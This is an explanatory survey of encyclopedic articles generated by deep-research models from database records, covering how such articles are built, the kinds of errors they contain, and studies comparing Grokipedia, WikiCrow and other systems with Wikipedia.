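# Encyclopedic articles written by deep-research models as training and test data: error checking and contamination

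## How a research model turns a database record into an article

A deep-research model, or research model for short, is a language model that plans searches, reads what it finds and writes a long text with citations. Google, OpenAI and Perplexity all offer one. A user can give it a structured record, a database entry made of named fields and values, such as a Wikidata item or a museum catalogue entry. The model can then write an encyclopedic article of a thousand words or more, called a generated article, from the record's few facts and its own searches. Automatically repeating this for every record in a database produces a generated corpus.

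Writing an article with a research model costs less than checking it. In *9 posts tagged “deep-research”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports paying $1.10 for one run of an OpenAI research model, which returned a list of 19 surviving orchestrions (mechanical instruments that imitate an orchestra). He had fact-checked one of them. Anyone who generates a million articles can't check them all either, and has to rely on a spot check, which means examining a small sample of claims or articles and inferring the quality of the rest.

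Automatic encyclopedia writing is older than language models. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) traces it to the first Wikipedia bot, which wrote articles from US census results, and reports that programs have produced over half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. Where a small-language Wikipedia lacks an article, Wikimedia's ArticlePlaceholder software displays the facts from the Wikidata item but writes no prose. Template programs like these add little to a record beyond fixed wording, whereas most of what a research model writes is not in the record.

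Developers use generated articles to train later models, which learn facts and style from them, and as a source of test questions or claims for a model to judge. A wrong date in training data can lead the trained model to give a wrong answer, while a wrong date in an answer key causes a correct answer to be marked wrong. Two larger hazards are benchmark contamination and model collapse. Benchmark contamination is the distortion of a test score because the model encountered the test material, or text derived from it, in training or through search. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and variety when developers train models on model output over several generations.

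### From eight fields to 1,500 words

In an invented example, a museum has a record headed "Thomas Ardley" with eight fields: occupation (clockmaker), year of birth (1791), place of birth (Ludlow), year of death (1858), place of work (Shrewsbury), master (Josiah Venn), known work (a longcase clock) and the date of that clock (1824). A research model turns this record into a 1,500-word article with about 80 claims, where a claim is one checkable statement.

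Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe STORM, a system they built at Stanford, in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*. To plan an article, STORM lists related topics, fetches the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles and uses them to derive five perspectives on the subject. For Ardley these might include a historian of clockmaking and a collector. STORM also adds a "basic fact writer". Each perspective then drives a simulated conversation of up to five rounds. One prompt makes the model ask a question, and another makes it break the question into search queries. A filter drops the sites that Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources would exclude. The model answers from the remaining sources, and the answer shapes its next question. STORM collected about 100 different sources per article when questions could build on earlier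 answers, and about 40 when the model had to write all its questions in advance.

The model then outlines the article. In STORM, it first drafts an outline from the title alone and then revises it using the conversations, so the model's memory influences the article before any writing starts. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* that an outline not based on the sources can include a heading such as "Controversies" with no document behind it, leaving the model to fill that section without a source. Their system, MOG, extracts single facts from web pages, groups similar facts and only then names the sections.

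The model writes each section separately, using the sources that best match its heading. A final pass removes repetition and adds an opening summary. STORM's model adds citations as it writes, while MOG adds them afterwards by matching each finished sentence to the stored facts that fit it best. This matching produces a well-referenced page, but it can also attach a reference to a sentence that the model drew from its training data instead of the sources.

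Yu and colleagues tested both systems on short Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged for expansion, which is fairly close to the case of a thin record. The human versions averaged 249 words and MOG's 2,049. About 96% of MOG's sentences carried a citation, but a judge model (a language model used to grade claims or articles) scored the support from those citations at about 82%. STORM's support score was 68% on these thinly documented topics, a group that would include a provincial clockmaker, and 77% on well-documented ones.

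A freer design lets the model choose its next step. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes WikiCrow, which writes articles about human genes for the research organisation FutureHouse. Given only a gene's name, WikiCrow writes sections on the gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance. For each section, the model can search for papers, gather evidence, follow citations from one paper to another, or answer, and it can search again if the first results look poor. The model answered fewer test questions correctly when it had to use the same tools in a fixed order. An average article was 1,219 words long, took about eight minutes to produce and cost $4.48.

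WikiCrow summarises each passage before using it to write the article, so a mistake in a summary enters the article under a genuine citation. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) looks for such errors by auditing the plan, the searches and the summaries as well as the final report. It argues that testing the report alone hides hallucinations that build up earlier.

STORM starts from a title and WikiCrow from a gene name, so neither paper tests whether a model can use a record's fields to identify the right person. Ardley's article depends most on this step. The eight fields in his record can distinguish him from any other Thomas Ardley, but only if the model uses them in its searches and checks each page it finds against them.

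### Where the 80 claims come from

The model copied each claim in the finished article from the record, took it from a retrieved source, recalled it from its training, or inferred it from other claims. Suppose that Ardley's article has 8 copied claims, one for each field in the record, plus 50 from sources, 12 recalled and 10 inferred. A checker who has only the record would be able to confirm about a tenth of the article. The counts other than the 8 are made up, and real proportions will vary with the system and the subject.

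| Claim in the article | Origin | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ardley came from Ludlow. | Copied from the record | Compare it with the birthplace field |
| In 1822 he advertised for two apprentices. | Retrieved source, a local newspaper | Open the cited page and read it |
| He went bankrupt in 1832. | Retrieved source about a namesake, a Shrewsbury maltster | Read the cited page, then compare the man's trade and dates with the record |
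| Most English longcase clocks of the 1820s had painted dials. | Recalled from the model's memory | Search afresh, as the model read no source for it |
| His workshop was among the busiest in the county. | Inferred from the advertisement | Find the premise and judge whether the conclusion follows |

Checkers label a claim supported if the evidence confirms it, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and unverifiable if the evidence does neither. The verdict depends on which evidence they consult. The claim about the advertisement for apprentices is unverifiable from the record but supported by the newspaper. *ClaimDB* (2026), a test in which models judge claims against large databases, has a separate label for claims about things the database has no place to record. These make up 12,644 of its 53,368 claims, but would be the great majority in Ardley's article.

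A checker can also try to reconstruct the record from the article. In *Beyond Tables* (2026), a model writes documents from database records, and an automatic validator tests whether the complete database can be recovered from each document. Human reviewers then remove documents with missing evidence or inconsistent relationships. The recovery test catches lost or altered facts well, but it is much weaker against additions. If an article falsely said that Ardley went bankrupt, all eight fields of his record would still be recovered correctly.

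That bankruptcy is the hardest of the five claims to catch because the newspaper notice is real and the name and town match. A checker who opens the citation and compares the wording will pass it. A fresh search may not help either. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), an encyclopedia that a model writes from memory, comes with an audit that retrieves evidence by the subject's name alone, so that the article cannot influence what the checker reads. This precaution is sensible, but a search for "Thomas Ardley" would find the maltster again. The checker has to use the trade and dates in the record to decide whether the page is about the same man.

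Inference is another source of error. Shao and colleagues examined the sentences that STORM's citations did not support and found mostly improper inferences and inaccurate paraphrases, with few outright inventions. The ten experienced Wikipedia editors who reviewed STORM's articles also found unverifiable connections between facts, or between a fact and the subject. The underlying facts may be sound. For example, the claim about the busiest workshop in the county is a guess based on a real advertisement.

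A hallucination is a claim that the model presents as fact without support from the record or any source it read. The remark about painted dials is therefore a hallucination, even though it is true. The bankruptcy claim is one too, because a notice about a maltster does not support a claim about a clockmaker. Skarlinski and colleagues use the word a little more narrowly, for confident statements with no basis in any existing source or evidence, which would exclude the remark about painted dials. Studies can therefore report different error rates because they count different things.

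Readers can't tell these claims apart by style. The released dataset *fake wikipedia* pairs each real Wikipedia passage with a faithful rewrite and an invented version. One real passage describes a car distributor's 1916 building in Waterloo, Iowa. The invented version, which reads just as well, describes a cattle company's 1875 headquarters in Waterloo, New York, with cast-iron columns and a mansard roof.

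### How much freedom the model has

Developers can reduce these problems by restricting what the model may add. The strictest method fills sentence templates from a database. van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, used it for the training data of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model. They wanted encyclopedic text but ruled out Wikipedia because its licence could bind any model trained on it. They used Wikidata instead, which has no such condition and stores facts as triples of subject, predicate and object. Their scripts turned each triple into a Dutch sentence. Phi-4, a small language model from Microsoft, then paraphrased the stiff results, and a filter removed trivial facts and private individuals without a Wikipedia page. The privacy rule is reasonable, but it would exclude many people about whom little more than a database entry exists, so this corpus is very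 different from the case of the obscure record.

The GPT-NL team divides synthetic data into two types. Type 1 comes from permissible and traceable sources, by translation or by transforming structured data. Type 2 is new text that a model writes when prompted on a topic, and the team gives encyclopedic paragraphs as an example. The team admits only Type 1, because nobody may be able to trace the facts in Type 2 text or show that their use is lawful, and because it wants to minimize hallucinations and material leaking from other companies' models. An article by a research model doesn't fit neatly into either type. A reader can trace its cited claims, at least in principle, but the 12 recalled claims in Ardley's article are Type 2 text mixed in with the cited ones.

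Templates can produce errors too. The GPT-NL paper illustrates its method with the triple "Willem-Alexander – noble title – Prince of Orange", which a script turns into a Dutch sentence saying that he has that title. He had it until 2013, when he became king and it passed to his daughter. The script copied the triple accurately, but the sentence is wrong because the triple had lost its dates.

*Common Corpus* (2025), a collection of openly licensed training text, does the same on a larger scale, with all of Wikidata turned into natural language in some 300 languages. The largest earlier effort, Google's KELM, had 15 million synthetic sentences in English. A slightly looser method gives a model a set of triples and tells it to write text that expresses only those triples. *Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting* (2025) describes a dataset of about 1.8 million such samples.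 According to the paper, their main disadvantage is that the text is very clean, has little detail and does not resemble real writing. This is the usual reason for giving the model more freedom in what it writes.

In *CONTINUOUSBENCH*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) let the model write more freely but required it to record which data it used. They needed facts that no existing model could know, so they invented 600 creatures called Geminon, modelled on Pokémon, and filled in most of their attributes at random. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the records to write about 1.5 million short articles, including encyclopedia entries, field journals, accounts of a creature's evolution and comparisons. With each article it had to return a provenance list, which is data stored with an article that identifies the field or source of each claim. The Geminon lists are less detailed than this definition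 suggests, because they name the fields an article uses without linking them to particular sentences. The model also got some field names wrong, so a script maps about 70 variants and misspellings to the proper names and discards whatever it cannot resolve. The team used the cleaned lists to count how many articles mention each fact and to choose test questions whose answers recur hundreds of times.

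One of the printed examples shows the limits of the method. The record for a creature named Boreling lists the ability "Berserk" without explaining it. The journal article adds that Berserk works only when the creature's health is low. An ability of that name works roughly this way in the real Pokémon games, so the model seems to have supplied the detail from memory. The provenance list has only "ability", so the recalled claim carries the same label as a copied one, even though the world is invented and the record was the only intended source. A claim-by-claim list would be more useful. For Ardley, it would lead a checker directly to the 1832 newspaper notice, though it would not show that the notice concerns somebody else.

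STORM and WikiCrow write from whatever they retrieve, while other systems write from the model's memory alone. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model only a title, a category and a language. Its sample output is a French article on the octopus, a subject that is well covered in any model's training data. According to the article, octopuses have no internal skeleton apart from the radula in certain species, but the radula is a toothed feeding organ, not part of a skeleton.

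Low cost is a large part of the appeal. *OpenGloss* (Bommarito, 2025) describes a synthetic dictionary with 60 million words of encyclopedic content, produced in under a week for under $1,000. That is more than 200 times cheaper per word than WikiCrow, partly because model prices fell between the two projects. Bommarito relied on automated quality checks, and a budget of that size would pay for little human review.

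### Corpora that already exist

Few released corpora were made by a research model that takes each record of a database, searches the open web and writes an encyclopedic article about it. The closest ones are about genes. FutureHouse's *WikiCrow* announced draft articles for the 15,616 human protein-coding genes that had no Wikipedia article or only a stub. FutureHouse, as quoted in Human Progress' *Automating Synthesis of Human Scientific Knowledge*, said the system made incorrect statements or inferences about 9% of the time. FutureHouse later used a million papers to extend the set to all of the roughly 20,000 human genes, and its *PaperQA2* reports that those articles were less accurate on average than Wikipedia's. For the improved version, experts graded 189 statements sampled from 240 new articles.

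Affinage, on the Whitehead Institute's website, is the most recent of these projects and covers 19,293 genes from the official list of human gene names. Its last run, in June 2026, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read papers and Claude Opus 4.8 to combine the findings. A fixed program, not the models, selects the papers for each gene. It searches titles first so that papers that only mention the gene do not crowd out those that explain how it works. Anyone can inspect the resulting reading list, but the process lacks the flexibility that helped WikiCrow. The entries are scientific annotations, a narrower form than an encyclopedia article.

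Other projects claim to be much larger. INSEAD's *Truth seeking AI creates worlds largest encyclopaedic knowledge portal* announces Botipedia, with "400 billion" entries in more than 100 languages, generated from curated archives and satellite feeds. As assurance of quality, INSEAD cites techniques "designed to avoid hallucination or intrinsic biases". A design aim is weaker evidence than an error count, but checking even one entry in a million would mean reading 400,000. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's models write, is better known, but much of it starts from existing Wikipedia articles rather than database records.

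Genes are also an easier subject than most. Each has an official symbol meant to be unique, and many have a scientific literature to consult. Clockmakers in a museum's catalogue are harder to research because they can share names with people in other trades, such as maltsters, and the catalogue entry may be the only reliable source on some of them.

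## How generated articles differ from human-written encyclopedia articles

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. By mid-2026 its site map listed 5.9 million pages, according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026). It is the generated encyclopedia that researchers have studied most, because Wikipedia covers the same subjects under the same titles and anyone can download both. Most of these studies measure the texts, for example by counting words and sources or by calculating how similar two versions are. Measurement can take in the whole corpus, but it can't tell which version is better. For that, an expert or a judge model has to grade generated articles against human ones, and such studies cover a few hundred articles at most.

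### How much of Grokipedia comes from Wikipedia

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly the whole site with Wikipedia. They downloaded 883,858 articles in the three days after the launch and paired them by title with Wikipedia's text of 28 October. They then cut every article into overlapping chunks of 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An embedding model turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two chunks with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

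cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the chunks are unrelated. The article's score is the average over its chunks.

About 56% of the articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia under its Creative Commons licence. Their average similarity to Wikipedia was 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the rest. Independently written articles on the same subject would also score well above zero because they would share much of their content, so a score of 0.77 does not mean that 77% of the text is the same. In both groups, the introductions are most similar to Wikipedia, and similarity falls steadily further down the page.

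The notice is an imperfect sign of copying. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal has no notice, but its opening matches Wikipedia's word for word, including the error "Commissioned on 1996". Other measures also give different estimates of how much xAI copied. *LLMPEDIA* puts Grokipedia's similarity to Wikipedia at 0.493, based on the words that two articles share, with more weight on rare words. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) summarises a study by Mohammadi and Yasseri that classes about two-thirds of the entries it compared as substantially rewritten.

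xAI did not choose pages for rewriting at random. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, modelled the choice from each Wikipedia page's views, references, recent edits and reverts (edits that undo somebody else's). A page with few views had an estimated 0.5% chance of appearing in Grokipedia at launch, and a page with very many views had an 83% chance. Among the pages that did appear, the number of references was the best predictor of rewriting, and pages with recent disputes were also likelier to change. Popular pages were less likely to change, other things being equal. The study counts every page with the licence notice as unchanged. This is not quite right, since Grokipedia publishes a log of the edits that its model made to those pages.

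Triedman and Mantzarlis found a similar tendency in a random sample of 30,000 articles. Those in Wikipedia's top quality grades were far more likely to lack the notice and to differ from the original, while xAI had mostly adapted the short and unfinished ones. Grokipedia is therefore limited as evidence about articles on subjects with few records, such as the clockmaker Thomas Ardley, because the model had most influence on subjects that people had already documented at length.

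The findings also depend on when Grokipedia was measured. Triedman and Mantzarlis studied version 0.1, which xAI soon replaced. In that version, the median article without the notice had an outline 4.6 times as long as Wikipedia's. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) report in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* that the average length of 1,394 articles on politicians fell from about 15,500 words to 6,500 in version 0.2. Mehdizadeh and colleagues, however, followed 69 heavily edited topics from November 2025 to September 2026 and found almost no change in typical length. xAI had either shortened those articles before November 2025 or never shortened them.

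### What the articles cite

Wikipedia's editors maintain a list of sources whose reliability they have often debated. Sources rated generally reliable on that list make up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, according to Triedman and Mantzarlis. Generally unreliable sources make up 2.9% and 5.4%, respectively. Citations to sources Wikipedia has blacklisted are rare in both, but 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles contain at least one, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Among articles without the licence notice, the figures are 11.7% and 0.9%.

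Part of this last gap must come from length, since an article with more citations has more chances to include a bad one. The list also favors Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's own editors wrote it, and it covers only 880 domains, which leaves most citations unrated. But Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result with scores that outside researchers had compiled from several expert ratings of news sites. Sources in the upper part of that scale make up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

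Some of Grokipedia's citations would be useless to a checker because they link to public conversations with the Grok chatbot. A verdict of "supported" would only mean that the same family of models had made the claim before. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 such links. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, cites one of these conversations for a sentence about a food scandal. The conversation began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt.

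Two studies disagree about whether Grokipedia or Wikipedia relies more on scholarly sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis ranked the web domains that each encyclopedia cites most and found 19 academic domains in Grokipedia's top hundred and only two in Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of articles and found that scholarly works make up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and about 10% of Grokipedia's. The results differ largely because the studies treat books differently. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations link to a scan or catalogue page on Google Books or the Internet Archive. In a count of domains, these links fall under Google or the Internet Archive, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the book itself, which was most often scholarly. Classifying the works cited is the better way to measure the evidence behind an article.

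One weakness of this comparison is that a model classified the cited sources. A second model agreed with it on 82% of a test sample. Where the two models disagreed, human coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time. The doubtful cases tend to fall between similar categories, such as news and opinion, so they are unlikely to explain the large gap in scholarly citations between Grokipedia and Wikipedia. That gap was smallest in science and technology, where scholarly works made up 25% of citations in the average Grokipedia article and 35% in the average Wikipedia article. In history and society, the shares were 14% and 36%. User-generated material, such as social media posts and forum comments, made up almost five times as large a share of citations in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia.

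The 1,000 articles also show that Grokipedia cites at a steadier rate than Wikipedia. Grokipedia averages 21.8 citations per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 5.5, and each additional 1,000 words adds about 21 citations, whatever the subject. Wikipedia averages 34.0, with a standard deviation of 16.0. Human editors cite more heavily where readers dispute a point, whereas Grokipedia's steady rate looks like what Mehdizadeh and colleagues call "a mechanical quota", though they can't confirm that one exists. If it does, a generated article's citation density is a poor measure of how well the model researched it.

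These figures seem to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found that Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia. Much of the difference comes from the samples, because Mehdizadeh and colleagues took the Wikipedia articles with the most revisions, which have unusually many references. They also counted each source separately when a footnote named several.

### Praise, blame and politics

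Rewriting changed the tone of articles more than their structure. Hadad and colleagues used software to extract who does what to whom from 395 pairs of articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. They then compared whether the main actors in each text support each other, conflict or do neither. More than three-quarters of the actors held nearly the same position in both encyclopedias.

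A small model, gemma3:4b, counted the sentences in the articles' opening sections that praise the subject and those that dwell on conflict. The two encyclopedias' scores correlated at 0.41 to 0.65, depending on the topic. The clearest exceptions were in American politics, where Grokipedia had more praise and less controversy for figures such as Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth. Because the model is small, the scores for single pages deserve less trust than the general pattern.

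Vlahos and colleagues had four stronger judge models rate the neutrality of whole articles. The judges found bias in 39% of Grokipedia's articles on members of government and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Their ratings varied widely, with DeepSeek's model rating 87% of all articles neutral and Anthropic's Claude only 25%. But all four rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, though the difference was very small in the ratings from Grok, the model that writes Grokipedia.

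The largest and most recent study of tone, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), scored the biographies of 1,614 American politicians sentence by sentence. A classifier estimated the probability that the author of each sentence supports conservatives, and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between the two. For Republicans, Grokipedia's lean was further right than Wikipedia's by 0.126 on average. For Democrats, the average shift was only 0.001 because both probabilities rose by about the same amount. Grokipedia's biographies of Democrats therefore contained more partisan-sounding language of both kinds.

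Koch and Posztos then compared lean with a politician's voting record in Congress. From the most liberal to the most conservative politicians, Grokipedia's lean rises about twice as steeply as Wikipedia's (slopes of 0.437 and 0.210). The classifier can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's views, and a longer article may describe more of those views. But the ratio of the slopes stayed near two among the third of pairs closest in length, so length is probably not the explanation.

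None of this shows that a research model would write with the same slant without editorial direction. xAI has not published how Grokipedia works. *LLMPEDIA* reports fragments of tool-calling text left in a published article, which suggests that the model retrieves sources while writing. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, has said that programmers told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete" (quoted in Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). The instructions behind those changes are unknown, so any difference from Wikipedia could come from the model's tendencies, the prompt, the choice of sources or a deliberate editorial policy.

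A few results offer limited evidence on whether the slant comes from the model or from its owner's policy. If Musk's preferences drove the slant, one might expect special favour for the politicians he backed. Koch and Posztos compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in comparable races without its money. Biographies shifted right by 0.172 in the first group and 0.156 in the second, a difference well within chance. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, which would be a tendency of the model and not a policy. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, the reporter Charlie Savage (2026) describes an entry whose basic biography was accurate but which added invented political content, and he attributes this to instructions to present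 a conservative viewpoint. Separating the two explanations would require giving several models the same Wikipedia articles and the same prompt.

### What similarity scores do not register

Koch and Posztos give an example in which the facts hardly change. Wikipedia says that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a bill in April 2019 prohibiting abortion after a fetal heartbeat is detected. Grokipedia reports the same signing but begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives rises from nearly 0 for Wikipedia's sentence to nearly 1 for Grokipedia's. An embedding would place the two sentences close together because they concern the same man, bill and month. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that their measure can miss such changes, including single words that alter how an event is portrayed.

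Invented facts can be just as hard to detect. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, found that Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist and added a line saying that her father died in May 2021. The citation led to a 2017 ranking of indie rock songs, which could not have reported a death in 2021. Suppose a developer filters a generated corpus by average similarity to Wikipedia. If 39 of an article's 40 chunks score 0.95 and the other, which contains an invented passage, scores 0.60, the article averages 0.94. The developer would keep it and might discard an accurate article that drew on better sources.

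Errors that falsely connect real things are subtler. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes one. According to Grokipedia, a *National Review* writer accused Savage on 4 August 2020 of having quoted a plea agreement selectively in a *New York Times* article of 30 July. Savage, both publications and the plea agreement are real, but neither article exists. Every name in the passage belongs in a biography of Savage, so its vector would look normal for the subject. Savage could not cite a source to refute the passage, because nobody publishes a statement that an article does not exist. He eventually submitted a Justice Department press release that gave the date of the agreement.

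Changes in emphasis and omissions also have little effect on the score because Triedman and Mantzarlis matched each chunk with its closest counterpart anywhere in the other article. This sensibly prevents a change of order from lowering the score, but it also means that a criticism can move from the last section to the introduction without affecting it. They noticed, for instance, that Grokipedia's article on the British prime minister Keir Starmer gives prominence to criticism of his time as a public prosecutor. If a passage is missing, another on the same theme will often be a fair match. A measure of omission has to start from a list of the facts that an article ought to contain.

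### Prose style

Grokipedia's articles also read differently, and some evidence on style comes from models unconnected to xAI. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave two models text from Wikipedia's Featured Articles, its highest grade, and from the corresponding Simple English pages, with only the instruction "Revise the following sentences". They also had one of the models write Wikipedia-style articles from titles alone.

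The models used fewer auxiliary verbs, fewer forms of "to be" and less passive voice than the human editors. The models' words and sentences were longer, and their text scored as harder to read on all six readability formulas. Such formulas use features like word and sentence length or the share of uncommon words, and don't measure whether an explanation is clear. Less passive voice may well make a text easier to follow, even if long words worsen its score.

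The two models were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, cheap models from 2024 that neither searched nor read anything for the task. Their exact habits are out of date, but the direction of the difference agrees with at least one reader's impression of a later system. In *Grokipedia*, Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, describes checking Grokipedia's article about himself at launch. He found the writing readable but noted longer sentences, repetition and a "slightly turgid" style. There are exceptions, such as the Canadian actress Ellen David's page on Wikipedia, which lists her films in one very long sentence. Triedman and Mantzarlis found Grokipedia's summary and table easier to read.

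The repetition may matter more than the turgid style in training data, because a million such articles will all contain the same habits of phrasing. A developer can detect the repetition with simple counts, but can't detect the Feist error that way.

### Research models against Wikipedia's Good Articles

*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a research model working on its own. It uses 100 Wikipedia articles that people created between March and December 2025, late enough to reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training. All had passed review as Good Articles, a grade just below the highest, and were chosen from 304 candidates for their many references and developed structure. Eleven research systems had to write an article on each subject without consulting Wikipedia.

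The test assesses writing and facts separately. For writing, Wang and colleagues drew 39 criteria from Wikipedia's guidelines on good prose, neutrality and breadth. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the human article with the generated one and picks a winner on each criterion, with no ties allowed. A system's score is the percentage of criteria it wins, so 50% means the judge picked the generated and Wikipedia articles equally often. The published scores are consistent with a split of 21 criteria for prose, 10 for neutrality and 8 for breadth, which would make the overall score mostly a measure of prose. For facts, another model extracts a list of facts from the Wikipedia article and checks how many appear in the generated one. It also checks whether the generated article's cited pages support its statements.

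| System, December 2025 | Criteria won against Wikipedia | Neutrality criteria won | Wikipedia's facts covered | Statements supported by the cited page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 58.3% | 46.1% | 28.8% | 67.0% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 53.6% | 54.2% | 21.0% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 35.2% | 26.1% | 30.8% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31.1% | 24.9% | 25.1% | 57.4% |
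| Grok Deep Search | 28.4% | 24.3% | 20.7% | 60.6% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27.4% | 20.4% | 29.2% | 28.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that research models fall well short of human experts. Their results support this for coverage, where no system reached a third. The results also support it for writing in nine of the eleven systems, but the two best systems won more than half of the writing criteria. All of these articles are a year old, so current systems probably write better, but it is unknown whether their coverage has improved as much.

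In the judge model's verdicts, Gemini 3 Pro's articles won 67% of the breadth criteria, although they contained only 29% of Wikipedia's facts. The 29% figure is somewhat too low because it excludes statements that cite the Wikipedia page itself, as about 23% of Gemini 3 Pro's statements did despite the ban. A generated article may also contain worthwhile facts that Wikipedia lacks. Even so, a judge model can evidently rate an article as broad when the article lacks most of what Wikipedia's human editors thought worth including.

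In the article on parasitic ants, every system gave the general definitions but missed specialist terms and exact figures, such as gene counts. Somebody might later turn details like these into test questions. Scores also tended to be higher for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more views, with a correlation of 0.48. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of material on the web, which would leave obscure subjects at a disadvantage.

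Contradictions are less common than omissions. For most systems, between 7.6% and 11.4% of statements conflicted with Wikipedia's facts. The highest rate was 24.7%, for LangChain with GPT-4.1. The rate of conflict with a system's own cited pages ranged from 2.9% to 6.9%. The support scores in the table are less precise, because a statement also counts as unsupported if the checker can't open the page.

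The writing scores are only as reliable as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with human annotators on 83.6% of 390 judgements across 10 pairs of articles. That agreement is respectable, but the winning system belongs to the same model family as the judge, and ten pairs are too few to rule out a modest bias toward that family. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, also scored well, which suggests that any such bias is not the main cause of the high scores.

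The neutrality scores are also relevant to Grokipedia. xAI's Grok Deep Search won 24.3% of the neutrality criteria, close to the 24.9% for OpenAI's system and 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same task. These criteria cover tone and balance in general, and few of the articles were on political subjects. Still, the similar scores suggest that encyclopedias published by xAI's competitors might also fall short of Wikipedia's neutrality. The scores are also consistent with Savage's view that Grokipedia's particular politics come from its instructions.

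### WikiCrow's blind test

In 2024, a set of generated articles did better than Wikipedia in a blind test. Skarlinski and colleagues used WikiCrow to generate 240 articles on genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. They drew 375 statements from the two sets, about half from each, and shuffled them. Expert researchers, who did not know which set a statement came from, marked each one as cited and supported, cited but unsupported, or missing a citation.

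In WikiCrow's articles, 13.5% of statements were cited but unsupported and 3.5% had no citation, compared with 24.9% and 13.6% in Wikipedia's. Some unsupported statements are true but cite the wrong source, so Skarlinski and colleagues checked the errors by hand. They counted 12 reasoning errors in WikiCrow's sample and 26 in Wikipedia's, where the text contradicts its sources, goes beyond them or has no support in any of them. The counts of attribution errors were closer, at 10 for WikiCrow and 16 for Wikipedia.

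Bayer reviewed the work with some surprise in *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"*, published in *The Signpost*, the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers. He points out that the graders followed looser rules than Wikipedia's, because they could accept a statement that its source did not directly support if an undergraduate biologist would know it. This may well have helped WikiCrow, since models readily supply general background from memory, although the same rule applied to both sets of articles. Bayer also found only 235 articles on the project's website instead of 240, and some of them seemed to have no Wikipedia counterpart. He credits the team with publishing its code, its data and the experts' ratings.

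The result is specific to gene articles. Wikipedia's gene articles are a weak baseline because few editors work on them, while WikiCrow could draw on a large research literature. Skarlinski and colleagues warn that a language model without access to retrieved literature would hallucinate at high rates. The test also assessed statements individually, so it could not show whether an article had left out a gene's most important function. The ranking of WikiCrow and Wikipedia might have been reversed on a measure like the coverage score in Wiki Live Challenge, but nobody tried one.

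### A journalist checks his own entry

In November 2026, Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, checked what Grokipedia said about him and reported two different failures. The first article merges him with another Bill Adair, a baseball player and coach who died in 2002. It says he played in the minor leagues for 19 years and briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 before he took up journalism, founded PolitiFact and won a Pulitzer Prize. He found too many errors in it to count. This is the Ardley problem in a real encyclopedia, because each half of the story could cite a genuine page about one of the two men. *LLMPEDIA* documents other articles that merge different people, including one that combines a politician with a basketball player and one that blends three people.

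The second article is about the right man and is labeled as fact-checked by Grok, but it has 32 errors by his count. Only seven seem to be details the model made up, including an award from Manhattan College and a claim that PolitiFact began with the Tampa mayoral race, so most of the errors have another origin, as in STORM's articles. The article also explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times.

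Adair read two articles about himself, so his review can't provide an error rate for the corpus. It is useful because he could check the articles in depth. He knows at once that he never won that award, whereas another checker might search for an hour and have to settle for "unverifiable".

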